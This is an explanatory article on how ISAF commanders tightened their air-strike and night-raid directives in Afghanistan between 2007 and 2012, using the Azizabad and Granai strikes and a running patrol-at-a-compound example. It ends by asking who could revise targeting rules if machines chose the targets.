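# Restraint in targeting: what commanders learned in Afghanistan, US civilian harm policy since, and who would revise the rules if machines chose the targets

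## What does restraint in targeting add to the laws of war?

The law of armed conflict is the body of international rules on how the parties to a war may fight it. Targeting restraint means limiting the use of force more than that law requires, as when a commander forbids an attack that a military lawyer would have approved. Much of the practical experience with such limits comes from Afghanistan. Between 2007 and 2012, successive commanders of the International Security Assistance Force (ISAF), the NATO-led force there until the end of 2014, repeatedly rewrote their orders on air strikes to spare civilians. The US Defense Department wrote lessons from that period into its Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan of August 2022 (the 2022 plan), and from 2025 it cut most of the plan's staff and funding.

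### What the law demands

*Tactical Directive on the Employment of Force*, a case study on Afghanistan by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), sets out three legal principles that apply to any attack.

Distinction requires attackers to tell civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military ones, and to aim only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker should expect it to cause civilian death, injury or damage that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The rule sets no numerical limit and allows some civilian deaths, even ones the attacker foresees. It judges an attack by what the attacker could expect beforehand, regardless of the actual outcome. The principle of precautions requires constant care to spare civilians. Attackers must take every feasible step to avoid or at least minimize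 harm to them, including in their choice of weapons and methods.

Suppose insurgents in a farmhouse open fire on a patrol. Shooting from the house makes it a military objective, so distinction no longer protects it. A family may be inside, so the patrol's commander has to weigh the civilian deaths he expects against what he gains by killing the gunmen, and consider a smaller bomb or another way of attacking. If he does this in good faith and the expected harm is not excessive, he may lawfully call in an airstrike.

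In the second half of 2009, orders in Afghanistan could forbid a strike that the laws of war allowed. General Stanley McChrystal, who took command of ISAF that June, wanted troops facing fighters in a building that might also hold civilians to leave if they could. His spokesman, Rear Admiral Gregory Smith, said that if "you can move away safely, you should do so", as the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S. to limit airstrikes in Afghanistan to help reduce civilian deaths* (2009). The U.S. Air Force's *Directive re-emphasizes protecting Afghan civilians* gives a similar example, in which a NATO force breaks contact with Taliban fighters in a compound and waits them out. A member of McChrystal's staff told the newspaper that the command accepted that the gunmen might escape. Troops in mortal danger with no other way out kept the right to strike.

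Where the law stops and restraint begins is open to argument, because the law requires "feasible" precautions. If the patrol can walk away without losing anything, then walking away looks like a feasible precaution, and one could argue that bombing the house breaks the law after all. Human Rights Watch leaned toward this view in *Airstrikes*, part of a 2008 study of bombing in Afghanistan. Colonel David Diner, a US military lawyer, had told its researchers that American planes sometimes dropped bombs without certain knowledge of who was in a compound. Human Rights Watch accepted that such an attack was not unlawful on its face if the target was valid, but questioned whether the attackers had taken all feasible precautions. McChrystal did not try to settle the point. In his directive he called civilian protection "also a legal and a moral issue" but based the order on operational grounds.

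Other orders required more than the law does, on almost any reading. A later ISAF directive, which the ICRC reproduces, required the commander approving a strike to determine that no civilians were present, a test that proportionality does not include, with exceptions for danger to ISAF and Afghan troops.

### A lawful strike that broke an order

On 4 May 2009, a few weeks before McChrystal arrived, American aircraft bombed targets in and around the village of Gerani in Farah province. General David Petraeus, who then headed U.S. Central Command, which oversaw American operations in the region, sent a brigadier general from outside Afghanistan to investigate. The command published a summary of the findings (U.S. Central Command, 2009).

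Taliban fighters had pinned down a column of Afghan soldiers and police with a few foreign advisers, and a team of US Marines came to get them out. The Marines used close air support, meaning air strikes against enemies near friendly ground troops. F/A-18F jets came first, and their pilots began with a show of force, which is meant to frighten enemies off without hitting anyone. Here they dropped flares; in other cases a pilot simply flies low over the position. The pilots then strafed the Taliban and later bombed them, while the ground commander watched each strike. The investigators found no sign that these strikes had hurt any civilians.

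Around sunset a B-1B bomber took over and made three strikes. Its crew and the ground commander had tracked groups of adults moving fast and evenly spaced across rough ground in the dark, and had taken them for Taliban units. Two of the groups went into buildings. The crew and the commander could not confirm whether civilians were already inside, and the bomber struck both buildings. One of these groups had been heading away from the friendly troops when it took shelter, and the bomber dropped a 2,000-pound bomb on it.

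The investigators concluded that all three strikes complied with the law of armed conflict. But they also found that the strikes had not followed all the guidance in the commander's directive then in force, and that this had probably led to civilian casualties. They put the civilian toll at about 26 but said it could be higher. The Afghan Independent Human Rights Commission had counted as many as 86.

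So the difference between the two standards was large enough to affect a whole village. The case also suggests that written orders for restraint should not be relied on too heavily, since one already existed and did not prevent the strikes. The investigators recommended clearer guidance for both planned operations and troops under fire, and immediate retraining, including for air crews based outside Afghanistan.

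### Rules of engagement, directives and the checks before a strike

Two kinds of order govern how soldiers use force within the law. Rules of engagement state when and how a force may use its weapons, and a tactical directive is a commander's written guidance on how to use force within those rules. McChrystal's directive of July 2009 left the rules of engagement unchanged, according to the Los Angeles Times, but it changed how he expected officers to use the freedom those rules gave them. General John Allen, who commanded ISAF from 2011, told his commanders to apply the directive, the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict consistently (ISAF 2011). No commander can waive the law, but a commander can tighten, loosen or withdraw a directive on his own authority, and so can his successor.

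Small differences of wording in rules of engagement have large effects. Human Rights Watch reported that American and other NATO troops in Afghanistan used the same rules on the offensive but different ones in self-defence. Both sets of self-defence rules allowed an air strike against someone who showed "hostile intent". NATO defined this as "manifest and overwhelming force", and the United States as "the threat of the imminent use of force". A senior American general added that imminent did not have to mean instantaneous. American units, even those under NATO control, could therefore call in an air strike lawfully and within their rules when allied units facing the same threat could not.

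Before a planned strike, staff make several checks. One is positive identification, which means reasonable certainty that a person or object is a lawful target. Another is the collateral damage estimate, a forecast of the civilian harm the strike may cause. Observers and aircraft may watch the place for hours or days to learn who comes and goes. Human Rights Watch found that these procedures worked well: only one planned air strike in 2007, and none in 2008, appeared to have caused civilian casualties.

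Nearly all the known harm from the air came instead when troops ran into insurgents unexpectedly and called for help. The main check then was a quick assessment by the controller on the ground who directed the aircraft, often under fire himself. He could be certain about the gunman at the window without knowing anything about the next room. *Directive Aimed at Minimizing Civilian Casualties* (Garamone, 2008) reported that General David McKiernan, McChrystal's predecessor, said immediate close air support was always more of a problem than a planned mission, and that a shortage of troops made the force rely more on aircraft. The argument about restraint in Afghanistan was therefore largely about hurried decisions and what soldiers should do when they did not know who was in a house.

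Civilians also died on the roads during escalation of force, the procedure by which soldiers warn, and then fire on, a vehicle or person who seems to threaten them, typically at a checkpoint or near a convoy. (Officers also use the phrase for the steps before an air strike, such as low passes and marking rockets.) In *Afghanistan, Assessment of ISAF Strategy*, his review of the war, McChrystal (2009) attributed to these incidents 14% of the civilians killed and 22% of those wounded over the latest six months on record. The incidents tended to happen in units with less training and weaker cohesion, and many Afghans did not understand the warnings. A frightened soldier who fires on a confused driver, taking him for a suicide bomber, may well have broken no law. Better signals and training can still prevent such deaths, so restraint in the broad sense includes these measures as well as prohibitions.

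### Why a commander would hold back

The generals who tightened these orders were fighting a counterinsurgency, in which the main aim is to win the population's support. McKiernan described the goal as making people feel secure and connecting them with their government. McChrystal wrote that ISAF's objective "must be the population" and not terrain or the destruction of insurgent forces. "The insurgents cannot defeat us militarily; but we can defeat ourselves," he added. On this theory, a bomb that kills four fighters and the family next door can be lawful and still leave the force worse off, because the neighbours stop giving information or start helping the insurgents.

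Whether Afghans responded that way is an empirical question, and many soldiers suspected that the extra limits put them in danger. Petraeus and Christopher Kolenda, a retired US officer, acknowledged in a 2016 article that the arguments for and against going beyond the law both had some merit. A commander who spares civilians because he needs their support also has less reason to do so in a war he thinks he can win without it, though his obligations under the law of armed conflict stay the same.

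### Two commands in one country

A commander's orders bind only the troops under that command, and foreign troops in Afghanistan served under two commands. ISAF began in December 2001 as a small force authorised by the UN Security Council to help secure Kabul. The Congressional Research Service's *War in Afghanistan* recounts that NATO took over ISAF in August 2003 and had extended it to the whole country by October 2006. The US-led Operation Enduring Freedom, which had begun the war in October 2001, ran alongside it. General Raymond Henault, a senior Canadian officer at NATO, told Canada's parliament in testimony recorded on openparliament.ca that the US-led coalition was "hunting Taliban and al-Qaeda" and ISAF was not. Operation Enduring Freedom also trained Afghan forces.

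ISAF's commander reported through NATO's chain of command to its supreme commander in Europe, while American forces outside ISAF reported to Central Command. An ISAF commander's restrictions on air strikes therefore appeared to apply only to ISAF. NATO officers complained to Human Rights Watch that the American-led mission ran operations in their areas without telling them and left them to deal with the civilian casualties from its air strikes.

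In October 2008 the Defense Department created a new headquarters, United States Forces-Afghanistan, and put McKiernan in charge of it while he continued to command ISAF. He could now give the same order through both chains of command, but he had more authority over some forces than others. He had "operational control" of American conventional units and some special operations forces, which is broad authority to organise and task them. He had only "tactical control" of other special operations forces, which is a narrower power to direct them in a given mission.

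Special operations forces worked in small, lightly armed teams, so they often needed aircraft when they met a larger enemy force, and critics blamed them for a large number of the civilian casualties. McChrystal brought most of them under his direct control only in March 2010, eight months after his directive, according to a New York Times story that The Tech (2010) reprinted. Amnesty International's *Afghanistan* (2010) welcomed the step and asked for more accountability. Petraeus, who succeeded McChrystal that summer, addressed his own directive to all ISAF and American forces under his operational or tactical control, as U.S. Central Command (2010) announced. Allen went further in 2011 and explicitly named American forces under Operation Enduring Freedom. In January 2011, some 18,000 of the 96,700 American military personnel in the country served outside ISAF, according to the Congressional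 Research Service.

### Who notices, and who can change the rule

A lawyer can tell a commander whether a strike is legal, but someone else has to notice when legal strikes are doing harm that ought to stop. Larry Lewis, an analyst who spent years on the casualty records, wrote in *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013), a Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis study for the US Joint Staff, that American forces had complied with the laws of war but found that this was not enough to minimize civilian casualties. Before 2009, he noted, legal advisers often covered civilian casualties in training by briefing troops on the law and the rules of engagement. This met the legal requirement, but some units said it did not adequately prepare them for what commanders later asked of them.

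In 2009, an Associated Press reporter watched a briefer tell McChrystal by video link that an air strike had destroyed a compound and killed the Taliban fighters who had retreated into it (Fox News, 2015). McChrystal asked how the troops had known that there were no civilians inside. "It could have been filled with kids," he said.

McChrystal could ask that question and also rewrite the order. Few others could do both. A pilot, a villager who digs out the bodies, or a human rights investigator who counts the graves may see that something is wrong but cannot change the directive. A president in Kabul can protest but does not command the aircraft. Two questions therefore recur in the history of these orders: who notices that the rules are too loose, and who has the standing to change them? They become harder to answer if a machine chooses the target and nobody is on the video link to ask about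 the compound.

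## What did the ISAF tactical directives order?

Between 2007 and 2011, ISAF's commanders issued at least seven tactical directives, and in June 2012 NATO added a separate limit on bombing homes. ISAF kept the full texts secret but published extracts from most of the later directives. The extracts leave out much that a soldier under fire would want to know, especially the exact conditions for calling in a bomb.

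A patrol under fire from a walled compound, the usual kind of house in rural Afghanistan, is a useful case for comparing the versions. The patrol leader can see a gunman at a window but not who else is behind the walls, and he can radio for aircraft that would reach him within minutes. The law may allow him to ask for a strike, but the directives added conditions, which changed from one commander to the next.

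### The first three directives, 2007 and 2008

General Dan McNeill issued the first directive in 2007. *The Strategic Costs of Civilian Harm* (Kolenda, Reid and colleagues, 2016), a study for the Open Society Foundations, reports that McNeill and his successor, McKiernan, both introduced stricter rules for air strikes and for entering Afghan homes and mosques. The exact wording of McNeill's directive is hard to find. *Minimizing civilian harm in populated areas* (Muhammedally, 2017) cites the December 2008 and July 2009 directives from NATO's website but takes the 2007 text from a redacted military study. Little is certain about what the 2007 directive required of the patrol at the compound, beyond a general tightening of the rules.

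McKiernan revised the directive on 2 September 2008. Two weeks later he told reporters, including Garamone, that about 90 percent of the new text repeated existing procedures. He wanted leaders to be discriminating with air and ground firepower, and to have Afghan soldiers or police search houses whenever possible. He also wanted ISAF to release information faster after allegations of civilian deaths. Central Command issued its own directive that month, after a strike at Azizabad, which Muhammedally describes as a call for rapid reporting and investigation.

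A strike on the compound still had to pass the existing checks, which McKiernan listed as positive identification of the target, limits on collateral damage, and control of the targeting from the ground. He described no check that would have made the patrol leader hold fire for not knowing what was in the other rooms.

A third version followed on 30 December 2008. NATO presented it in January as a key step toward avoiding civilian casualties, with guidance on searching homes and fighting insurgents who hide among the population. Trend's *NATO troops ordered to do more to avoid civilian casualties* (2009), which carried a report by China's Xinhua news agency, lists several of its terms. Commanders had to show "proportionality, restraint and utmost discrimination" when engaging the enemy, train their troops in ways that would reduce the need for deadly force, and investigate civilian casualties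 immediately with the Afghan authorities. ISAF units would operate without Afghan forces only in exceptional cases.

McKiernan was now more precise about searches. Afghan forces would lead every entry into a home, mosque or cultural site unless there was a "clear and identified danger" from the building. A gunman at the window is surely such a danger, so the patrol leader could have taken his own men through the gate. For air strikes, McKiernan listed virtues for him to bear in mind but didn't specify when he had to stop. Two officers who had read the directive carefully might therefore have made different decisions, one bombing the compound and the other driving away.

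### McChrystal's directive of July 2009

McChrystal signed the best-known directive at the start of July 2009. NATO released an unclassified version on 6 July, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. It is about a page long, and McChrystal devoted much of it to his reasons. The ICRC reproduces this version with the deletions marked.

These were counterinsurgency reasons. He wrote that ISAF would win by separating the insurgents from the people, and he warned against "the trap of winning tactical victories" while suffering strategic defeats.

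McChrystal told commanders to count civilian casualties as harm to the mission when they weighed a strike, in addition to applying the legal test of proportionality, because in the long run those casualties turned Afghans against the force and made the mission harder. If bombing a compound would kill four gunmen and probably two children, a lawyer asks whether the children's deaths would be excessive in relation to the military gain. The commander also has to ask whether any gain would remain if the children's relatives turned against the force.

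McChrystal conceded that a more disciplined use of force carried risks for his troops, and he told leaders to reduce those risks where they could. But he argued that an alienated population would put the troops in far greater danger.

#### The limits on strikes

The directive restricted strikes on houses in two ways. McChrystal first told leaders at all levels to "scrutinize and limit" close air support and similar force against residential compounds and other places where civilian casualties were likely, which left the judgment to the officer. He then set a stricter rule for residential compounds, which troops could attack with air-delivered weapons or indirect fire (artillery and mortars, whose crews usually cannot see their targets) only under "very limited and prescribed conditions". ISAF deleted those conditions from the public version, citing operational security, as insurgents who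 knew them could have planned ambushes around them.

The harder rule did not mention rifles or machine guns. The patrol leader could still shoot back at the window.

#### Self-defence

A note in the directive preserved commanders' right to protect the lives of their men and women, provided that "no other options" would effectively counter the threat. ISAF also deleted McChrystal's list of those options. The released text doesn't specify who decides that no options remain. It could be the patrol leader, the controller who talks to the aircraft, or an officer at a distant headquarters. These people see different things and run different risks, so who decides matters a good deal to the troops outside the compound.

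#### Houses and mosques

McChrystal also tightened the rules on entering buildings. Afghan forces should always be the ones to enter Afghan houses, with the support of local authorities and with regard for local sensitivities about women. McKiernan's version, six months earlier, had made an exception for danger from the building, but the released sentence on houses in McChrystal's directive does not include that exception. ISAF troops could enter or fire on mosques and other religious or historical sites only in self-defence, and Afghan forces would carry out any search.

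If the gunman had been firing from a mosque, the patrol could have shot back only in self-defence, even with rifles. If he had been in a house, the patrol leader could have shot back but should have had his Afghan partners enter it. It is unclear from the released text what the patrol leader should have done if he had no Afghans with him.

#### What the patrol leader should do

In late June, a coalition official told a reporter that McChrystal would order troops to break away from militants hiding among villagers, according to the Pulitzer Center's *U.S. to limit air power in Afghanistan* (2009). The U.S. Air Force account describes this only as an option, and the released text contains no command to withdraw. The deleted conditions may have included such a command, or the official may have been explaining what McChrystal wanted.

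Two versions of the compound example are fairly easy to decide. If the patrol can leave safely, it should leave or wait, and it can't call for a bomb unless one of the secret conditions applies. If the gunman has the patrol trapped in a ditch with a wounded man and nothing else has worked, the leader can call for a bomb in self-defence.

In a harder, intermediate case, the patrol can get away, but only by crossing 200 metres of open ground or abandoning a vehicle. The public text leaves open whether such a dangerous retreat counts as one of the "other options". McChrystal wrote that he could not prescribe the right use of force for every situation on a complex battlefield. He expected his troops, down to the most junior, to absorb his intent and act on it, which he called a cultural shift. Kolenda and colleagues report that he repeated the message in training and at a series of town-hall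 meetings with soldiers. This approach lets officers use their own judgement, so they can reach different conclusions about the same order.

The directive seems to have changed little for part of the force. In AINonline's *ISAF Adopts UK Air Rules* (2009), senior commanders of Britain's Royal Air Force, which supplied the most air power in Afghanistan after the United States, said the directive brought ISAF into line with long-standing British procedure. One summed up the principle as "if there is doubt, there is no doubt", meaning that the crew does not release the weapon. British officers had an interest in portraying their own service as more careful than others, but if they were right, one national force already had a version of the rule before McChrystal wrote it down for all of them. The British rule also added a second check on strikes, because a pilot who doubted what was in the compound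 could refuse even after the patrol leader had asked for a strike.

### Petraeus's directive of August 2010

Petraeus took over ISAF in July 2010, after soldiers' complaints about the restrictions had reached the Senate. He reviewed McChrystal's directive and replaced it on 1 August. ISAF (2010) said the new directive refined the old one, keeping much of it and clarifying passages that might have led to misperceptions.

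#### No extra restrictions from below

Under the most unusual clause, subordinate commanders could not "further restrict this guidance" without Petraeus's approval. In the 2016 article that the ICRC reprints, Petraeus and Kolenda explained that the directives Petraeus inherited were generally sound, but that some commanders below him had been adding their own limits. These limits mattered most when a target appeared during an operation and troops had to act fast. Kolenda and colleagues describe requests going up the chain of command for approval while the chance to strike passed. Petraeus told them that the layers of approval and "second-guessing" in some units had been excessive.

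A battalion commander who had required a colonel's signature for every strike near a village now had to drop that requirement or ask Petraeus, the commander of the whole force, to approve it. The clause protected patrol leaders from extra restrictions imposed by cautious superiors. But an officer who learned, for example, that families in his valley tended to shelter in compounds during a fight could no longer tighten the rules there on his own authority.

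#### A stricter test for a strike

Petraeus combined this with the requirement that whoever approved a strike first establish that no civilians were present. An officer who could not assess the risk to civilians could not authorise the strike, except under two conditions. ISAF withheld the details of these conditions, but they concerned the risk to ISAF and Afghan forces.

Petraeus's rule made uncertainty itself a reason to refuse a strike. Under the law, and apparently under McKiernan, an officer who was unsure who was in the other rooms could make an honest estimate and go ahead. Petraeus's rule was also broader than McChrystal's, at least as released. It applied to air-delivered weapons and indirect fire in general, so a strike on an orchard or a ditch would need the same check as one on a residential compound, where McChrystal's hard limit applied.

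Kolenda and colleagues read the rule more narrowly, as applying only to strikes that were neither in self-defence nor planned in advance. The released sentence makes no exception for planned strikes. Kolenda advised three ISAF commanders, so he has a stake in how their orders are judged, but he also probably knew more than the published extract contains.

Under Petraeus's directive, troops also could not assume that a damaged building was empty. According to ISAF's summary, the test was whether civilians might be inside, regardless of whether the building had already been hit or looked too damaged to live in.

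Petraeus kept McChrystal's note on self-defence almost word for word, including the condition that no other options were available. He also reassured troops, writing that they should have the confidence to take "all necessary actions when it matters most" and that it was a moral imperative both to protect Afghan civilians and to use every asset to help soldiers in trouble. He expected every patrol and operation to include Afghan forces. If that was impossible, the officer who approved the operation had to know.

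The released text is clearer than any earlier one about the patrol at the compound. The leader cannot call a strike on the compound, because he cannot see who is inside, and so neither he nor the officer who approves strikes can establish that no civilians are there. The only exceptions are if his situation meets one of the two secret conditions or if he has no other way to save his men.

The extract does not give the rank of the approving commander. It is also unclear what should happen if the patrol leader *does* see a child in the yard. The published exceptions apply to cases where nobody can assess the risk, which is not true here, so the text, read literally, forbids the strike unless self-defence requires it. Yet ISAF's summary mentions guidelines for situations in which civilians "are known, or are likely to be present", which suggests that the secret part covered such cases in more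 detail.

Central Command's copy of ISAF's *Gen. Petraeus updates guidance on use of force* (2010) marks where some of the extract's missing text was. The marks appear at five points, including just before the rule on strikes and just after the note on self-defence.

### The two directives of 2011

Petraeus issued another version on 7 July 2011. Little about it is public, and the date comes from the announcement of the directive that replaced it. Kolenda and colleagues mention a 2011 directive from Petraeus, probably the same one. It expanded ISAF's tracking cell, the headquarters team that collected and studied records of civilian casualties, into a Civilian Casualty Mitigation Team that would analyse the data better, make recommendations and deal with outside organisations. It is unknown how the July version would have treated the patrol at the compound.

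Muhammedally explains that headquarters could also revise a directive between full versions by issuing a fragmentary order, a short instruction that amends an existing one. The rules in force on a given day may therefore have differed from the last text ISAF published.

Allen's directive of 30 November 2011 aimed to eliminate the civilian casualties that ISAF caused and to minimise the rest, whereas Petraeus had spoken of reducing civilian deaths to an absolute minimum. The main new requirement was that troops presume, "until otherwise apparent", that every Afghan was a civilian, that every compound was a civilian structure, and that civilians were present wherever there was evidence that people lived.

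A presumption is what a soldier must assume until he has evidence against it, so it decides the cases in which he never gets any. In the compound example, the three presumptions have to be judged separately. The man firing from the window has made it apparent that he is not a civilian. He has arguably done the same for the building, since fighters are using it. But if there is washing on a line or smoke from a cooking fire, the third presumption still holds, and the patrol leader has to act as though a family is at home, because a gunman in one room is no evidence that the other rooms are empty.

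The released portions of Allen's directive require force to be necessary, proportionate to the threat and precisely delivered, but they do not spell out what follows from that belief. They contain neither Petraeus's ban on strikes in cases of doubt nor McChrystal's limit on bombing compounds, and they name no approving officer. Allen may have kept all of these in the classified part, and dropping them would have been odd given his aim.

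Allen's published wording on self-defence was more permissive than that of his predecessors. He wrote that his direction "in no way compromises" the inherent right of every individual and unit to take appropriate measures. The extract omits the earlier condition about having no other options. Compared with the unclassified pages from 2009, those from 2011 required a patrol leader to assume more about who was in a house, but gave him more freedom to act if his own men were in danger.

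Allen also gave the patrol leader more to do after a strike. Troops had to inspect the site on the ground whenever insurgents or civilians might have been hurt, unless that would put them at greater risk, and to investigate every allegation of civilian casualties. Commanders had to investigate apparent breaches of the directive even if nobody had been hurt, which is a sensible way to find bad habits before they kill someone. If the patrol leader bombed the compound on a guess and it turned out to be empty, his superiors were still supposed to investigate.

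Some commanders worried that the directive would restrict them too much. Allen told Kolenda and colleagues that he answered them with data showing that most of the ordnance ISAF used fell in open country, where most of the fighting was. The mistakes came in the far fewer cases in populated areas, where troops usually had another way to deal with the threat. He said the commanders supported the change once they understood the analysis, though he was recalling this several years later.

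### Orders on night raids and on the road

Separate orders covered two other ways ISAF troops harmed or antagonised civilians. The first was the night raid, in which soldiers enter a home after dark to find a suspect. McChrystal issued rules on raids early in 2010, and NATO released excerpts that March. He wrote that nearly every Afghan he spoke to called night raids the greatest irritant, although few had experienced one. He also warned that a man who hears strangers in his house at night will reach for a weapon to defend his family, and that the soldiers may take him for an insurgent.

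Commanders now had to consider all other feasible options before a night raid (Office of the Secretary of War Public Affairs, *Command Issues New Rules for Night Raids in Afghanistan*, 2010). Afghan forces had to take part in every raid and be the first people the occupants saw and heard. Women would search women, and troops had to leave receipts for anything they seized. According to the Red Deer Advocate's *Top commander bans night raids without Afghan troops present*, the Canadian military said it was already doing what McChrystal asked. The British had said much the same about air strikes.

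Allen reissued the rules for night operations on 1 December 2011, a day after his main directive. His version, which ISAF (2011) released in part, allowed troops to go in at night only if darkness or timing gave them an advantage over a daytime operation. They had to begin with a "soft knock", in which an Afghan calls out to the occupants and gives them time to understand and comply. If the ground commander thought this too dangerous, he had to seek authorisation for a forced entry. The released text does not name the officer who could grant it.

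The second group of orders dealt with shootings at checkpoints and near convoys. In December 2008, McKiernan required troops to give unambiguous signals and warnings and to repeat them. McChrystal issued a driving directive at the end of August 2009. Kolenda and colleagues report that ISAF's commanders also asked the countries that sent troops to improve training before deployment, including a shift from written warnings, which many Afghans could not read, to commonly understood visual signals.

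### The limit of June 2012

On 12 June 2012, six days after a strike in Logar province, NATO ordered pilots not to drop munitions on civilian dwellings, according to a timeline in Action on Armed Violence's *Air power in Afghanistan* (2014). Petraeus had made a strike depend on whether civilians were present, which somebody had to judge from a distance and often in a hurry. The new limit depended on the kind of building, so a pilot who could identify a house did not need to know who was in it.

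This leaves the patrol leader little argument for a bomb, and he should not expect one. The compound is a dwelling, and Allen's presumption treats it as civilian until the facts show otherwise. Citing the gunfire as proof would be a strained reading of an order about homes, since the directives had been trying to deal with insurgents firing from homes since 2008. The right of self-defence that Allen had guaranteed seven months earlier presumably still applied if the patrol was about to be overrun.

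In February 2013, after a strike that Afghan forces had requested killed ten civilians in Konar province, President Hamid Karzai barred those forces from calling for foreign air support in residential areas. General Joseph Dunford, who had succeeded Allen, said the coalition could operate effectively despite the ban, according to a *Washington Post* article that the ICRC reprints. The ban did not apply to ISAF, so on a joint patrol in a residential area, an American officer could still request air support under ISAF's exceptions, while his Afghan counterpart could not.

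## Did commanders or outside critics bring about the change?

Generals signed all of these orders, but there are several possible explanations for why. Commanders may have learned in the field that bombing villages hurt their own cause. President Karzai, the UN mission, reporters and human rights groups may have forced the change on a reluctant military. Counterinsurgency doctrine may have made protecting civilians a military aim, or a few terrible strikes may have shocked the command into acting.

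### The case for each explanation

The best evidence that commanders learned for themselves predates all the directives. In early 2004, Lieutenant General David Barno, who had taken charge of the American-led coalition the previous October, stopped pre-planned air strikes on local Taliban leaders, though he still allowed close air support for troops in a fight. Porter (2008) reports in *Fears of Blowback Nixed Airstrikes in 2004* that Barno thought of Afghans' tolerance of foreign troops as a "bag of capital", which his forces used up too fast whenever they killed civilians from the air or knocked down doors. He also thought the intelligence behind the strikes was often wrong. According to Northern Nevada Business Weekly's *Afghan leader calls in U.S. commander after Afghan complaints*, Karzai called Barno in that August over heavy-handed searches, but that was months after Barno's decision.

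Kolenda (2016), in *Civilian Lives and the Fate of Campaigns*, describes his own similar change of mind at a lower rank. In 2007 he commanded a task force in the Afghan mountains and regarded civilian deaths as a sad but inevitable part of war. After one of his officers died in battle that July, the officer's replacement began talking at length with village elders. They said they had welcomed the Americans, but then came fighting, dead relatives and house searches. Local rivals had also fed the Americans false intelligence to settle old scores. One target was a famous commander from the war against the Soviets, who had at first supported the American presence. After American forces hunted him, he started the insurrection that Kolenda was there to fight. Kolenda, who had learned much of this lesson from the elders, pressed the importance of protecting civilians on McChrystal before the general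 took over ISAF, and then went to Kabul with him.

The case for the critics starts with the military's record of getting the facts wrong and resisting correction, which meant it could learn little until someone else supplied the evidence. Petraeus told Kolenda and colleagues that American commanders at first tended to presume that the dead were "bad guys" and pushed back against complaints, sometimes in public. In probably a majority of cases, he said, it turned out a few days later that civilians had died. David Sedney, a former Pentagon official, said "we'd dig our heels in even more" when new information contradicted the American account.

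Outside critics also proposed remedies before ISAF adopted its best-known ones. In September 2008 Human Rights Watch urged the United States to make an adequate collateral damage estimate before bombing in support of troops under fire. The Afghan Independent Human Rights Commission argued for restraint in a report on air strikes and night raids, saying that whether foreign and government forces had broken the law mattered less than whether they could have done more to prevent harm.

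In *From Principle to Practice* (2014), a case study of air strikes in Afghanistan, Astri Suhrke of the Chr. Michelsen Institute in Norway found that the US military seriously tried to reduce the risk to civilians only when its doctrine changed to stress the need for popular support. Consistent pressure from political and humanitarian groups for more transparency and accountability had "little immediate, observable effect". If she is right, even accurate criticism could change very little until officers had a military reason to act on it.

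The evidence that disasters drove the change comes from the US military's own Joint Civilian Casualty Study, which Sarah Sewall of Harvard and Larry Lewis, the analyst of casualty records, wrote in 2010. The Nation (2013) obtained a copy and quotes it at length. Sewall and Lewis concluded that ISAF's guidance had "chased" lessons from particular incidents, often those with many deaths or heavy press coverage. They linked three strikes to three changes in the orders.

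### Early complaints and early rules

In 2005, Karzai first appealed in public to ISAF to reduce civilian casualties. The "Karzai 12", a set of rules for approving operations, dates from the same year. In his 2013 study for Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis, Lewis judged that neither these rules nor the first tactical directive of 2007 reduced high-profile incidents.

Strikes on local Taliban leaders resumed after Barno left in 2005, and Porter cites Air Force figures showing that bombing missions rose from 86 in 2004 to nearly 3,000 in 2007. The increase was partly due to a shortage of soldiers. An American official said in May 2007 that without air power the force would need "hundreds of thousands of troops". A president's protests and a list of rules could do little against this reliance on air power.

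McNeill's 2007 directive was strict, though it later became obscure. According to Sewall and Lewis, it allowed air strikes on a compound only when troops were taking fire from it or faced an imminent threat from it, and had no other way to protect themselves and accomplish the mission. McNeill also gave a counterinsurgency reason, writing that whenever the force harmed civilians or their property, "we diminish our effectiveness". So the main restriction and the main argument for it were in writing before any of the three strikes that supposedly produced them. The Nation reports that troops often ignored such orders.

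### Azizabad, August 2008

On the night of 21 August 2008, American special forces and Afghan commandos went to Azizabad, a village in Herat province, to find a Taliban commander. When armed men fired on them, the troops called in a gunship and a drone. Kolenda and colleagues trace the operation to a quarrel between two local contractors for US forces, one of whom had reported the other as Taliban. The accused contractor's militia had fired on the patrol. Many of the dead were visitors who had come for a memorial ceremony.

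ISAF first announced that the strike had killed 30 militants and denied any civilian deaths. U.S. Central Command then announced that a military inquiry had found that 30 to 35 Taliban and five to seven civilians died. UN investigators went house to house, collected names and ages, and found convincing evidence that about 90 civilians had died, 60 of them children.

Phone videos of the bodies and a New York Times investigation made the official count hard to defend, and on 7 September McKiernan ordered a new review. Its author, Brigadier General Michael Callan, raised the civilian toll to 33. According to RFE/RL, he still held that the strike was defensive, rested on credible intelligence and complied with the law of war. In a letter to the US defense secretary, Robert Gates, Human Rights Watch (2009) called the inquiry deeply flawed, objecting among other things that Callan had dismissed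 villagers' evidence by questioning their motives.

McKiernan revised the tactical directive on 2 September, five days before he ordered the new review. American officials were still insisting that only a handful of civilians had died. The outcry explains the revision better than learning from the field does, because the command had not yet accepted what had happened there. However, McKiernan's staff may have started working on a revision before the outcry.

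The new text did remove one permission. Under McNeill's version, troops could bomb a compound to protect themselves and accomplish the mission, whereas McKiernan allowed it only to protect the force, according to Sewall and Lewis. McKiernan extended ISAF's tighter policy to American troops that October, but it didn't cover special operations forces outside his command, Porter reports, and such forces had fought at Azizabad.

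ISAF headquarters had not been persuaded either. In November 2008 it complained to a visiting UN Security Council delegation that accidental deaths in its operations received too much attention compared with the insurgents' deliberate killings. Azizabad had more effect on President Karzai, who had already criticised foreign forces for years over civilian casualties. His chief of staff told Kolenda and colleagues that it was a turning point.

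### Granai and McChrystal's arrival

The strikes at Gerani (usually spelled Granai), in the Bala Baluk district of Farah, came in May 2009, eight months after McKiernan's revision. The death toll was again disputed. Stars and Stripes (2009) reported the American estimate of about 26 civilians, the Afghan commission's count of 97, and an Afghan government figure as high as 140. The commission's 97 included 65 children and 21 women. Those two groups total 86, the number Central Command attributed to the commission, so the American summary may have left out the men.

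Lewis thinks the Granai strikes prompted the major efforts that followed, both in ISAF and in the United States. The dates support his view. Two weeks after the strikes, Admiral Mike Mullen, the most senior American officer, said in Washington that the United States could not succeed in Afghanistan by killing Afghan civilians. On 8 June, Petraeus approved the findings of the inquiry he had ordered. U.S. Central Command's summary recommends that troops treat avoiding civilian casualties as "a fundamental aspect of mission success" when there is no direct or imminent threat.

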